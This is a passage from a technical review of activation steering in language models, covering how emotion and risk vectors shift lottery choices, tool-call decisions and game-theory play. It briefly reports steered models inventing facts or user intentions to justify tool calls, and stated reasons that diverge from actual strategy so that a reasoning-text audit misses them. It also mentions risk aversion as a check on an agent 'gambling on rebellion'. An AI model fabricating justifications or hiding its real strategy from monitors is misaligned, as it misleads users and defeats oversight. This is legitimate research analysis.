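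This result rules out the simple explanation that a fear vector makes a model cautious only by raising the probability of the words that name the sure option when it answers. The shift remained with the vector off during the answer, so much of the influence must enter earlier, while the model is reasoning. That influence could still be fairly crude. For instance, the vector might tip the model toward the sure option the first time it writes down a preference.

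The test does not show whether the effect reaches the answer through the fearful words or through the altered hidden states. When a model writes its answer, it draws on both the words and the stored results of its computation for every earlier token, and those results still reflect the vector's influence. A cleaner test would copy the steered reasoning as plain text, give it to an unsteered model and ask for an answer. If the shift remained, the words alone would be enough to cause it. Steering only the answer would also be a useful comparison. Tak and colleagues describe their test as an initial one, and it covers a single model at the top of its recommended range.

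### Decisions that form before the reasoning

Even if the influence enters during the reasoning, the reasoning may not be what determines the choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different choice, whether a model calls an external tool such as a weather service or replies without one. They trained a linear probe to predict this choice from the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning. They tested it in two models and on two sets of questions. Given a random case that ended in a tool call and a random case that did not, the probe scored the first as more likely to end in a tool call more than 90% of the time.

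They then took the difference between the average hidden states for the two decisions and added this vector to Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often this reversed the model's decision at the highest strength used, with 100 questions in each direction.

| Test questions and direction | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| When2Call, toward calling a tool | 62% | 29% |
| When2Call, away from calling a tool | 49% | 18% |
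| BFCL, toward calling a tool | 53% | 27% |
| BFCL, away from calling a tool | 26% | 20% |

When steering changed the decision, the model's reasoning often justified the new one. For example, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music, but when steered toward tool use, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the steered responses on When2Call. They agreed on the category for 58 of the decisions that had changed to a tool call, and in 53 of those they found that the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

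The model had also reasoned longer, before steering, about the decisions that changed. In the When2Call test of steering toward tool use, unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for decisions that steering later changed and 158 for those it didn't. The vector may therefore have changed mainly the closer decisions. If emotion vectors work the same way on lotteries, they should first change choices where the EV gap is near zero, which would shift the choice curve without flattening it.

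But written reasoning probably matters more for choices between lotteries than for decisions about whether to use a tool. A model can often tell from the request and the list of tools whether any tool fits. With lotteries, if choice curves are nearly flat when thinking is off, the model probably hasn't worked out which option is worth more before it starts to write. Training the same kind of probe on the lotteries would test this. If the probe could predict an unsteered model's choices from the hidden state before the reasoning, the written calculation would matter less than it seems to.

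### Does reasoning make a model easier to sway?

There is good evidence that reasoning improves risky choice, from several model families, from the same Qwen3 weights with thinking on and off, and from separate experiments by Ge et al. The claim that reasoning also makes models more susceptible to emotion has weaker support. The tool-call results are consistent with it, but they cover only one model and a vector unrelated to emotion. Lin and colleagues found that reasoning enlarged the effects of emotion vectors in most of their small models, but it enlarged the effects of random vectors about as much.

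One difficulty in comparing choices with thinking on and off is that the model receives more steering when it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues add their vector throughout the prompt and the response, so thinking mode adds hundreds of steered tokens before the decision. The imbalance may be greater for Tak and colleagues, who steer only newly generated text. With thinking off, that text is just the answer, and the choice may already be set before the vector has much effect. Steering the same number of tokens in both modes would give a fairer comparison.

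The effect of steering also depends on the shape of the choice curve. Suppose a fear vector lowers the log-odds of gambling by 1 on every question. A model with a flat curve at 50% would then gamble 27% of the time. For a model with a steep curve (a slope of 5), the gambling rate over the whole lottery set would fall by less than one percentage point, because most of its choices are far from the balance point. If steering only pushed on the final answer, reasoning would therefore make a model much harder to sway. But the vectors visibly moved Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, which suggests that they changed something larger, such as the margin it required before gambling or how often it lost track of the question.

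With thinking on and a fear vector at 35, Qwen3-4B still made better choices than a model with a flat curve and no added emotion, because it took good gambles more often than bad ones. Reasoning gave no such protection under the fear prompt.

Models can sometimes correct themselves while a vector is still acting on them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from the task and looked for cases where the model explicitly restarted, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and then returned to the topic. Llama-3.3-70B did this at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often. Instructions and fine-tuning on examples of self-correction both made it more common. The fearful Qwen3-8B trace contains a similar attempt. Just after writing that it was shaking, the model wrote, "Wait, no, that's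 not right. I need to think about the money." It then wrote a few sentences about the money before losing track of the question again.

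## Steering toward risk instead of an emotion

The fear vector that made Qwen3-4B more cautious came from texts about fear, which had nothing to do with lotteries. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) instead built a vector from a model's own choices between gambles. A vector they made from words about risk and safety gave much less control over choices than this one did. Emotion vectors also come from text, so they may have the same limitation.

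### Building a vector from a model's choices

The method, which Zhu and colleagues call self-alignment, first measures a model's preferences and then finds a direction in its activations that tracks them. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, chooses between two gambles. Every gamble can pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differ. The experimenters keep the gamble the model picked, replace the other with a random new one, shuffle the order and ask again. They repeat this for 3,000 choices and never include earlier choices in the prompt.

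This is a Markov chain Monte Carlo procedure, which samples from an unknown distribution by taking many random steps, each depending only on the current position. If π(z) stands for how strongly Gemma favours gamble z, the procedure assumes that Gemma swaps z for a new gamble z′ with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

If Gemma favours z′ three times as strongly as z, it accepts a swap from z to z′ 75% of the time and a swap back 25% of the time. In the long run the chain spends three times as long at z′ as at z, so the share of time it spends at each option shows how strongly the model prefers that option. Gemma's preferences did not resemble the predictions of expected utility theory or prospect theory, which is a reason for caution about fitting prospect-theory parameters to other models.

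In the second stage, the experimenters ask Gemma to say in one word how much each gamble appeals to it, and record the activations. They fit a lasso regression, which predicts the preference from a weighted sum of the activations and sets many of the weights to zero. The remaining weights, scaled to length 1, form the steering vector. Adding this vector should make the model seek risk, and subtracting it should make it avoid risk.

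However, the map shows Gemma's preferences among gambles, which are different from its preference for risk. A 100% chance of $100 should rank near the top for anyone, although it involves no risk. Risk preference only shows up clearly between options of equal expected value, such as a certain $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. Zhu and colleagues fitted the regression to the whole map without first removing the effect of expected value, so their vector may at least partly represent how attractive a gamble is.

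### Certainty equivalents and risk words

One of the two baselines uses certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser considers exactly as good as the gamble. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example for a chooser whose utility for x dollars is −exp(−0.01x). For an even chance of $100 or nothing,

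certainty equivalent = −100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ $38.

This chooser would take the gamble over a sure $37 but would take a sure $39 over the gamble. The gamble is worth $38 to this chooser, which is $12 less than its expected value of $50, and that difference is a measure of risk aversion. By the same formula, the earlier gamble with a 40% chance of $138 is worth about $36, so this chooser would take the sure $50 instead.

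Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma how much of a $100 stake it would pay to play each gamble, then used these prices instead of the preference map in the same regression. Prices are a doubtful measure for language models, because Qwen3-4B would pay more for household items than it would sell them for. The method also has the same weakness as the map. A risk-neutral model would price each gamble at its expected value, so the resulting vector would represent expected value rather than risk.

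The other baseline is the average difference in activations between 20 risk words, such as "danger", "volatility" and "gamble", and 19 safety words, such as "certainty", "protection" and "prudence". These lists mix an appetite for risk with the presence of danger. "Daring" describes someone who likes risk, but "peril" and "accident" describe things most people avoid. "Loss" is on the risk list and "gain" is on the safety list. Adding this vector could make the model bolder, but it could just as easily make a gamble look more dangerous.

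### What the vectors did to choices

Zhu and colleagues tested the three vectors on four well-known choices.

| Risky option | Sure option | EV gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | Win $3,000 | +$200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | Win $5 | $0 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | Lose $3,000 | −$200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | Lose $5 | $0 |

They added each vector at every token, one layer at a time, with strengths from −900 to +900. Gemma answered "A" or "B" without reasoning, and they read its choice from the probabilities of the two letters. To find the best layer, they measured how much the probability of choosing the risky option rose from −900 to +900, averaged over the four questions. The best layer was 41 for the word vector and 39 for the other two. Even at layer 41, the word vector had little effect, while the two vectors built from Gemma's answers about gambles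 moved its choices in the intended directions.

These results measure how often the model makes risky choices, not how sensitive those choices are to EV. Two of the four questions have an EV gap of zero, and of the other two, one involves gains and the other losses, so the questions can't provide a choice curve. The score used to pick the layer also increases with saturation, as Hedges' g does, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gambles under positive steering and never does under negative steering.

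Part of the result could also come from the vector making one answer letter more likely, regardless of what that option says. Layer 39 is close to the output, so the model has little computation left in which to use the vector. In the printed example, the gamble is option A. Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of the options when measuring preferences, but they do not report doing so in this test. If the gamble was always option A, any vector that made "A" more likely would appear to increase risk-taking. Testing random vectors and swapping the order would have helped to rule this out.

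The result for choices also comes from a single model. The smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct picked the risky option every time before steering, and none of the vectors noticeably changed its choices.

### Risk ratings and written opinions

The same methods also changed how risky the models rated 150 real-world activities, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, on a scale from 1 to 7. The vector from the preference map had the largest effect in both models and both directions. Which of the two baselines had the larger effect was less consistent.

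| Model | Steering | Largest to smallest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Toward risk | Preference map, certainty equivalents, words |
| Gemma-2-9B | Away from risk | Preference map, words, certainty equivalents |
| Gemma-2-2B | Toward risk | Preference map, words, certainty equivalents |
| Gemma-2-2B | Away from risk | Preference map, words, certainty equivalents |

Zhu and colleagues write in their discussion that both vectors built from behaviour consistently outperformed the word vector, but for the ratings only one of them did. The evidence for that vector's narrowest lead, over certainty equivalents in the first row, is also weaker than they report. They give p < 0.01 for a t-value of 2.41 with 149 degrees of freedom, but a two-sided test gives about 0.017.

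Steering the larger model's ratings was most effective at layer 8 with the vector from the preference map, layer 28 with the one from certainty equivalents and layer 2 with the one from words. Zhu and colleagues compare this pattern to the way people perceive before they decide. But a separate regression produces the vector at each layer, and the preference-map and certainty-equivalent vectors agree only in the later layers. Their correlation is −0.63 at layer 1, 0.04 at layer 10 and 0.64 at layer 41. Two measures of one preference should give similar directions, so it is unclear what the preference-map vector at layer 8 represents.

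In the text test, the larger model completed sentences such as "I think cheating on an exam". It used phrases such as "slightly risky" more often with positive steering at the final layer, and more disapproving ones such as "never right" with negative steering. The evidence is a set of word clouds and examples, and some of the examples show little change. In one, the model called cheating "wrong" when steered in one direction and "a very bad idea" when steered in the other. A later copy of *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, in the University of California's eScholarship repository, makes the same claims in its abstract.

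### Vectors from choices and vectors from descriptions

A larger experiment gives better evidence that choices are good data for deriving a vector meant to change choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They measured behaviour with the balloon task and a card game in which the player chooses how many cards to turn over and a loss card ends the round. They also gave the models two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities.

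Each effect in the table is the difference between the results of adding and subtracting a vector, in units of the standard deviation for random vectors. An effect passed if it exceeded 3.5 of these units in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Passed on behaviour | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
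| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality descriptions | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors derived from descriptions made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but did not make them take more risks, even at eight times the strength. Vectors derived from task instructions seemed to do both, but they relied heavily on surface cues. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for such cues, including one for choosing larger quantities, these vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for vectors derived from the models' own choices.

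But the choice vectors were specific to their tasks. A vector built from one of the two games had only 7% as much effect on the other, which is hard to reconcile with a general appetite for risk. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found something similar without steering. The directions that separated going bankrupt from stopping voluntarily were far from parallel across three gambling tasks, although a small set of directions together separated the two outcomes in all three.

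The fear and anger vectors changed Qwen3-4B's choices between lotteries, which is unexpected given these results. Emotion vectors are closer to the description vectors in this comparison than to the choice vectors, so one would expect a fear vector to change what a model reports about itself but not how it gambles. Written reasoning may explain the difference. Kocielnik and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, read each choice directly from the probabilities of the possible answers, whereas Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing first. A vector that mainly changes how a model writes has more chance to affect a choice when the model writes before choosing. Testing the description vectors in thinking mode would test this explanation.

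The word baseline is also a poor substitute for emotion vectors because it uses 39 isolated words, while emotion vectors come from whole texts. A fairer comparison would build one vector from Qwen3-4B's own lottery choices and another from fearful texts, then test both on the same choice curves.

### Moving the switching point

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) measured choice curves for a risk vector in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They offered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a choice between a certain 50 tokens of game money and a 50% chance of a prize, which they raised in steps. They ran each condition with 40 simulated participants. A risk-neutral chooser would switch to the gamble at a prize of 100 tokens.

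One method increases two risk-related features of a sparse autoencoder. Another adds a vector from a linear probe trained to predict from the activations whether the model had chosen the gamble. The table shows roughly where the model switched.

| Condition | Prize at the switch | EV gap at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 125 | +12.5 |
| Two risk features, stronger setting | 65–70 | −17.5 to −15 |
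| Probe vector, over its full range | 30–200 | −35 to +50 |
| Prompt with a "slightly risky" persona | 20–25 | −40 to −37.5 |
| Prompt with six reasoned examples | 97–101 | −1.5 to +0.5 |

With the probe vector, Fan and colleagues could choose a switching point in advance and steer the model to it with an average error of about 2 tokens. Persona prompts gave much coarser control. A "barely risky" persona had no effect, and a "slightly risky" one made the model gamble at almost any prize. The difference between persona prompts and the probe vector resembles the one between emotion prompts and emotion vectors in Qwen3-4B. The prompts with examples kept the model close to risk-neutral, no matter how many of the examples showed the gamble being chosen.

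If the curve still switches sharply, the model's choices are still somewhat sensitive to the prize, but they may no longer make sense. When the prize is below 50, even winning the gamble pays less than the sure amount, so no appetite for risk can explain a switch at 30. The lower end of the probe's range therefore shows control over the model's answer more than over its risk preference.

The probe may also have learned to detect large prizes rather than risk-taking. It was trained on the model's choices in lotteries where only the prize varied, and the model mostly chose the gamble when the prize was large. If so, adding the probe's vector would make the model act as if the prize were bigger. That would shift the choice curve without flattening it, but the effect might disappear in a choice between two gambles with equally large prizes.

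Fan and colleagues describe the switch as gradual at a moderate setting of the two features and sharper at a stronger one, so the stronger setting did not obviously flatten the curve. Their main results include switching points but no fitted slopes. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also strengthens a risk-aversion feature while a model chooses between a stock-market fund and US government bonds. The prompt includes no odds or payoffs to vary, so this experiment cannot measure EV sensitivity either.

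### Testing for too much caution

Research on risk-averse agents has produced a more demanding test. Some safety researchers want AI agents to be moderately risk-averse, so that an agent with bad goals would accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on rebellion. Dhoot and colleagues use one set of questions in which the best choice for the chooser with the $38 certainty equivalent competes with a small chance of a much larger payoff. In a second set, the best choice competes with a safer option that only an excessively cautious chooser would prefer. A model that always chose the safest option would do well on the first set and badly on the second.

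*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that activation steering worked poorly on the first kind of question in Qwen and Gemma models and better in Llama. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised the rate of moderately cautious choices from 2.45% to about 65%.

Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models to behave like a character described as moderately risk-averse. Their trained version of Gemma-4-31B nearly matched a model that had the full description in its prompt. But the trained model was too cautious every time on gambles close to the point of indifference, where a small change in value should reverse the choice. Similar gambles would show whether a model steered with a fear vector still accepts one that is only slightly better than its new threshold.

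## Games played by small steered models

In a lottery the player is told the odds, but in a game the odds depend on what someone else decides, so the player has to guess them. Lin and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors change how small language models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, make such decisions. They made vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from 241 short descriptions of emotional events, about 40 per emotion. They compared each model's choices with and without steering.

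### Seven games

Four of the seven games involve a clear risk. In the escalation game, players keep adding to their stakes in a contest that only one can win, and a player who quits loses what they have put in. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder names a price without seeing the other bids, and a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves less profit. In the trust game, the first player sends money that grows before it reaches the second, without knowing how much the second will return. In the stag hunt, a player can catch a hare alone or go after a more valuable stag, which requires the other player's help.

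The other three are the prisoner's dilemma, the ultimatum game and the beauty contest, in which players try to anticipate one another's guesses. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The trust and ultimatum games have two roles each, and each role is a separate task, so there are nine tasks in total.

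The stag hunt is the game most like the earlier lotteries. Suppose a hare is worth $5 and a share of the stag is worth $12 if the partner helps. For a player who thinks the partner is 60% likely to help, the expected value of hunting the stag is $2.20 higher than that of taking the hare (0.6 × $12 − $5). At 35%, it is $0.80 lower. Fear could therefore make a model choose the hare by lowering the probability it assigns to the partner helping, even if its attitude to risk stayed the same.

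The scenarios came from three sources. Lin and colleagues searched records of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, for moments that matched the structure of one of the games. For a trust game, they looked for moments when one player became more exposed to another who could later return the favour. They did the same with StarCraft II, a computer war game, where a rapid military build-up counted as escalation. The third source was a language model, which wrote workplace scenarios for a wide range of occupations. Two of the researchers then checked whether the scenarios fitted the games.

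This variety makes the decisions more realistic than a list of lotteries, but it doesn't produce a choice curve. The study's two measures record how far decisions move and in which direction, without accounting for what the options are worth. A steered model could score the same on both whether it still responded to payoffs or ignored them. An ultimatum game with offers from 1% to 50% of the sum would be a better test, since a model that still responds to payoffs should reject fewer offers as they increase.

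### Drift and aligned drift

Lin and colleagues call the first measure normalized drift magnitude, or drift for short. If y₀ is the decision without steering, y₁ the decision with steering and R the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers, then

drift = average of |y₁ − y₀| / R

The second measure, normalized aligned drift, takes account of direction:

aligned drift = average of d × (y₁ − y₀) / R

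Here d is +1 if the emotion should raise people's answers, −1 if it should lower them, and 0 if there is no clear prediction. In an invented example, a model can send between $0 and $10 in a trust game and sends $6 when unsteered.

| Emotion added | Amount sent | Predicted change in people | Drift | Aligned drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | $4 | Less | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Disgust | $7 | Less | 0.1 | −0.1 |
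| Sadness | $9 | None | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.2 | +0.03 |

This model's decisions move by a fifth of the possible range, but the movements in the human direction and against it nearly cancel.

For a yes-or-no decision, drift is the share of answers that change. A model that could no longer process the question and answered at random would have a drift of 0.5.

Aligned drift is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues took the human predictions from a literature review and used the appraisal-tendency framework where the evidence was sparse or mixed. A low score can therefore mean that a model's choices differ from the theory rather than from observed human behaviour. The score is also limited because emotions with no predicted direction count as zero. In the escalation game, only anger (persist more) and fear (persist less) have a predicted direction. If all six emotions moved decisions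 equally far, even a model that matched both predictions would have an aligned drift only a third as large as its drift.

### Large movements with little human direction

When the 23 models in the main results reasoned in writing before answering, their drift averaged about 0.26 and their aligned drift about 0.03. The table shows six of these models under the same condition.

| Model | Drift, all games | Aligned drift, all games | Aligned drift, ultimatum responder | Aligned drift, escalation |
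|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.393 | 0.063 | 0.329 | 0.067 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.376 | 0.061 | 0.320 | −0.014 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.000 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.381 | −0.015 |

Earlier work that used prompts instead of steering also found that emotions change models' decisions differently from people's. Mozikov and colleagues reported that cooperation sometimes fell even under positive emotions.

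Fear and anger vectors shifted Qwen3-4B's lottery choices in the expected directions, but its decisions in these games showed almost no tendency to shift as people's do. Weaker steering may be part of the reason. For the lotteries, Tak and colleagues added a vector of length 1 at a strength of 35 to each of two layers, for a total of 70. For the games, Lin and colleagues steered the middle third of the layers, which is 12 in this model, at strengths of up to 1.5. That totals at most 18 if their vectors also have length 1. The vectors and tasks also differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

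The ultimatum game is the exception, and it accounts for much of the overall alignment. Excluding the responder's decisions lowers the average aligned drift of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.063 to about 0.030. But a model can also match the human pattern by accident most easily in this game, because Lin and colleagues predict more rejection for anger, disgust, fear and sadness. If an unsteered model accepted every offer and any sufficiently strong vector made it answer at random, the steered model would reject half the offers and count as human-like for all four emotions.

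The size of the drift fits this explanation. In the ultimatum responder's role, it was 0.453 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.472 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.486 for InternVL3-1B, all close to the 0.5 expected from random answers. Real rejection driven by emotion could also produce these numbers. Separate rejection rates for unfair and generous offers would help distinguish the two explanations, since an angry responder should still accept a generous offer.

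Lin and colleagues describe the escalation results as a reversal of human expectations in several models, but "no consistent direction" is a better description because the negative values are very small. Their final benchmark has 12 escalation scenarios, which with six emotions makes 72 decisions at one steering strength. If the results rest on these scenarios, the value of −0.014 for Qwen2.5-0.5B amounts to a net change of one yes-or-no decision against the prediction.

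The changes in decisions were fairly repeatable. Lin and colleagues sampled answers from three Qwen2.5 models instead of always taking the most probable one, and decisions differed significantly from the unsteered baseline in 256 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and steering strength. The direction of the effect changed between repeats in 71 of the 378 combinations (19%). These tests show that steering changed decisions, but steering with a random vector could also pass them.

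### Random vectors moved decisions as much

Lin and colleagues ran a random-vector control. The last two columns of their main table give average drift under emotion vectors and under a random vector. For Llama-3.2-1B these are 0.393 and 0.401. The first must be the emotion average, because it equals the mean of the nine task columns, so the random vector produced slightly more drift. The pattern holds across the 23 models.

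| Average drift | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors | 0.225 | 0.256 |
| Random vector | 0.228 | 0.263 |

The study therefore gives no evidence that how much the decisions moved is related to emotion. Lin and colleagues conclude that emotion steering makes decisions vulnerable across model families, but their control suggests that these models are vulnerable to disturbance in general.

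Emotion vectors could still have a specific effect despite equal drift, because two vectors can change the same number of decisions but change different ones. Any emotion-specific effect would have to appear in the direction of the changes. The average aligned drift is slightly higher for emotion vectors, at about 0.03, than for random vectors, at nearly zero. The near-zero score is also evidence against confusion as the explanation for the ultimatum result, because confusion in that game alone should have raised the random vectors' average. But that score is hard to interpret without knowing which predictions the researchers used to calculate it, since a random vector has no emotion and therefore no predicted direction.

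The random-vector results are also oddly regular. With reasoning, the random vector produced more drift than the emotion vectors in all 23 models, always by between 0.005 and 0.008, although drift itself ranged from about 0.13 to 0.39. One would expect a random vector to cause noticeably more drift than the emotion vectors in some models and noticeably less in others. Without reasoning, the difference ranged from −0.005 to 0.011. Recomputing the column from the raw decisions would show whether the pattern comes from the models or from how the researchers calculated the averages.

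The comparison is also fair only if the two kinds of vector have the same length. A vector of 2,048 random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, has a length of about 45. Unless the researchers rescaled it, this vector would disturb a model far more than an emotion vector of length 1.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes a successful control. Random vectors of the same length as the emotion vectors also changed the probabilities the models assigned to the names of emotions. In one test, a random vector raised the log-probability of the target emotion by 0.21 and that of the other emotions by 0.22. The emotion vectors, by contrast, affected their target differently from the other emotions. A measure like drift does not capture this selectivity.

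*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a vector derived from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, and applies it to the trust game. The model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when the researchers added the vector and 2.8% when they subtracted it. These opposite effects would be unlikely if steering had merely confused the model. The researchers also ran placebo tests to check that the vector wasn't simply raising or lowering every numerical answer. Because the vector concerned generosity rather than emotion, the results don't show that a fear vector would work equally well.

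### More strength, little more movement

If a vector causes the drift, applying it more strongly should usually increase the drift. In many models, drift depended only weakly on strength. When Lin and colleagues raised the strength from 0.6 to 1.5, drift in runs without reasoning rose by 39% in Phi-4-mini but by only 12% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-3-4B it barely changed, from 0.2272 to 0.2281.

One possible reason for the Gemma result is the scale of the model's activations. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* found that steering at similar strengths changed readings along emotion vectors by tens in Llama-3.2 and by thousands in Gemma-3. If Gemma-3's hidden states are correspondingly large, a vector at a strength of 1.5 may be too small to have much effect. That would explain why increasing the strength made no difference, but not why the steered and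 unsteered decisions differed by nearly a quarter of the possible range.

The vector might instead have already had its full effect at 0.6, or something else might have differed between the two conditions, such as the software that produced the answers. Running the steering code at zero strength would test the second possibility, because with greedy decoding and an otherwise identical setup, the drift should be exactly zero.

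### Whether the fear vector represents fear

The self-report test described earlier gives a separate reason to doubt the fear vector, since fear didn't win at any of the 88 layers at a strength of 1. But that test steered one layer at a time, while the games involved steering many at once.

The 88 layers belong to three Qwen2.5 models with 24, 28 and 36 layers, so the games involved steering 8, 9 or 12 layers together. If the effects added up, a strength of 1 across 12 layers would be like a strength of 12 at a single layer. In the self-report test, fear did not win at any single layer at a strength of 10 either. Adding strengths is only a rough guide because later layers transform what earlier ones add, but it gives little reason to expect that the fear vector worked in the games. Repeating the self-report test with the layers and strengths used in the games would show directly whether it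 did.

A vector that pointed away from fear would also fail this test. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and statistical software sets it by conventions that have nothing to do with fear. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026) describes these conventions: Stata makes the entries add up to a positive number, Matlab makes the largest entry positive, and R makes the first entry non-negative.

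The sign is easy to fix. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, measures how far positive and negative example texts lie along the component and reverses the vector if the positive ones score lower. It is unclear from Lin and colleagues' results whether they made such a correction. The anger vector passed the self-report test at some layers, so it probably points the right way there, but there is no similar evidence for fear. Each layer has its own component, so the sign could also differ between layers, and the effects would then partly cancel when the researchers steered several layers together.

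A vector with the wrong sign would not affect drift if adding and subtracting it disturb the model equally. But it would turn human-like shifts into shifts against the human prediction, so some of the mismatch with human predictions could come from how the researchers made the vectors. They should use the example texts to determine the sign, because choosing the sign that gives more human-like game results would make the comparison with humans circular.

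Even with the right sign, the first component may be a poor choice. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every emotional text differs from its neutral partner by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector, but principal component analysis cannot, because the differences do not vary. With real texts they do vary, but the direction of greatest variation can reflect topic or style rather than emotion. With about 40 texts per emotion, it would take little computation to check how well the individual differences agree with the final vector. Braun found that this agreement predicts whether steering works.

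### Reasoning and the attempt to audit it

Written reasoning increased drift in 18 of the 23 models. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.158 to 0.239. The random vector's drift also increased with reasoning, in 19 of the 23 models and by about the same amount on average. Aligned drift stayed near 0.03. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early emotional disturbance grows as the model reasons, but reasoning seems to have amplified disturbance of any kind, without making the decisions more human.

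This could happen because the vector changes one word early in the reasoning, not necessarily an emotional one. Everything the model writes afterwards can then change too, and the new argument may lead to a different choice.

Lin and colleagues also found that, in Qwen3's thinking mode, drift and the number of emotional words both increased with the length of the reasoning. Longer texts contain more words of every kind, so the proportion of emotional words would be more informative than the count. Drift may increase with length because closer decisions both take longer and change more easily, as in the tool-use experiments described earlier.

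To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the reasoning. When the classifier flagged an answer, they asked the model to reflect and answer again. The table compares this audit with leaving out the reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Reasoning with audit | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
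| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.284 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.237 | 0.228 |

The audit lowered drift by 4% to 9%, and turning reasoning off lowered it more in all five models. This doesn't justify turning reasoning off, because drift measures only how far a model moves from its unsteered answer, and models that answer lotteries without reasoning often choose badly even when unsteered. It is also unclear how much the classifier contributed, because a second look at randomly chosen answers might have worked as well, and Lin and colleagues report no such comparison.

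This kind of audit relies on problems showing up in the reasoning text. *Persona Vectors in Games*, which steers models toward traits such as altruism and forgiveness, found that a steered model's stated reasons can differ from its actual strategy. A model could therefore make a different choice while the classifier still labeled its explanation normal.

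## Learning from losses in the Iowa Gambling Task

In the games, a steered model had to guess what another player would do. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player doesn't know the payoffs and can learn them only by taking cards. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, gave people a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks of cards, and asked them to make as much profit as they could. Every card from decks A and B paid $100, and every card from C and D paid $50. Some cards also carried a penalty, which players saw only after turning the card over. The game stopped after 100 cards.

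The penalties eventually make A and B losing decks. The table shows the running total for a player who draws from only one deck, calculated from the card-by-card schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*.

| Deck | After 4 cards | After 8 cards | After 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (frequent penalties) | +$250 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B (one large penalty) | +$400 | +$800 | −$250 |
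| C (frequent penalties) | +$150 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D (one moderate penalty) | +$200 | +$400 | +$250 |

On average, players lose $25 per card from decks A and B and gain $25 per card from C and D, so the expected value of a card is $50 higher in a good deck than in a bad one. The usual score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B.

When a lottery states its odds, a model can calculate the expected value. In the Iowa Gambling Task, it has to estimate each deck's value from the cards it draws, so a low score can mean that it tried too few decks, misjudged them, or judged them correctly and still chose badly. People also choose differently when they learn the odds from experience. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) gives the example of a choice between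 £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. Most people take the gamble when they read a description of it, but most take the £1 when they learn the odds from repeated draws.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

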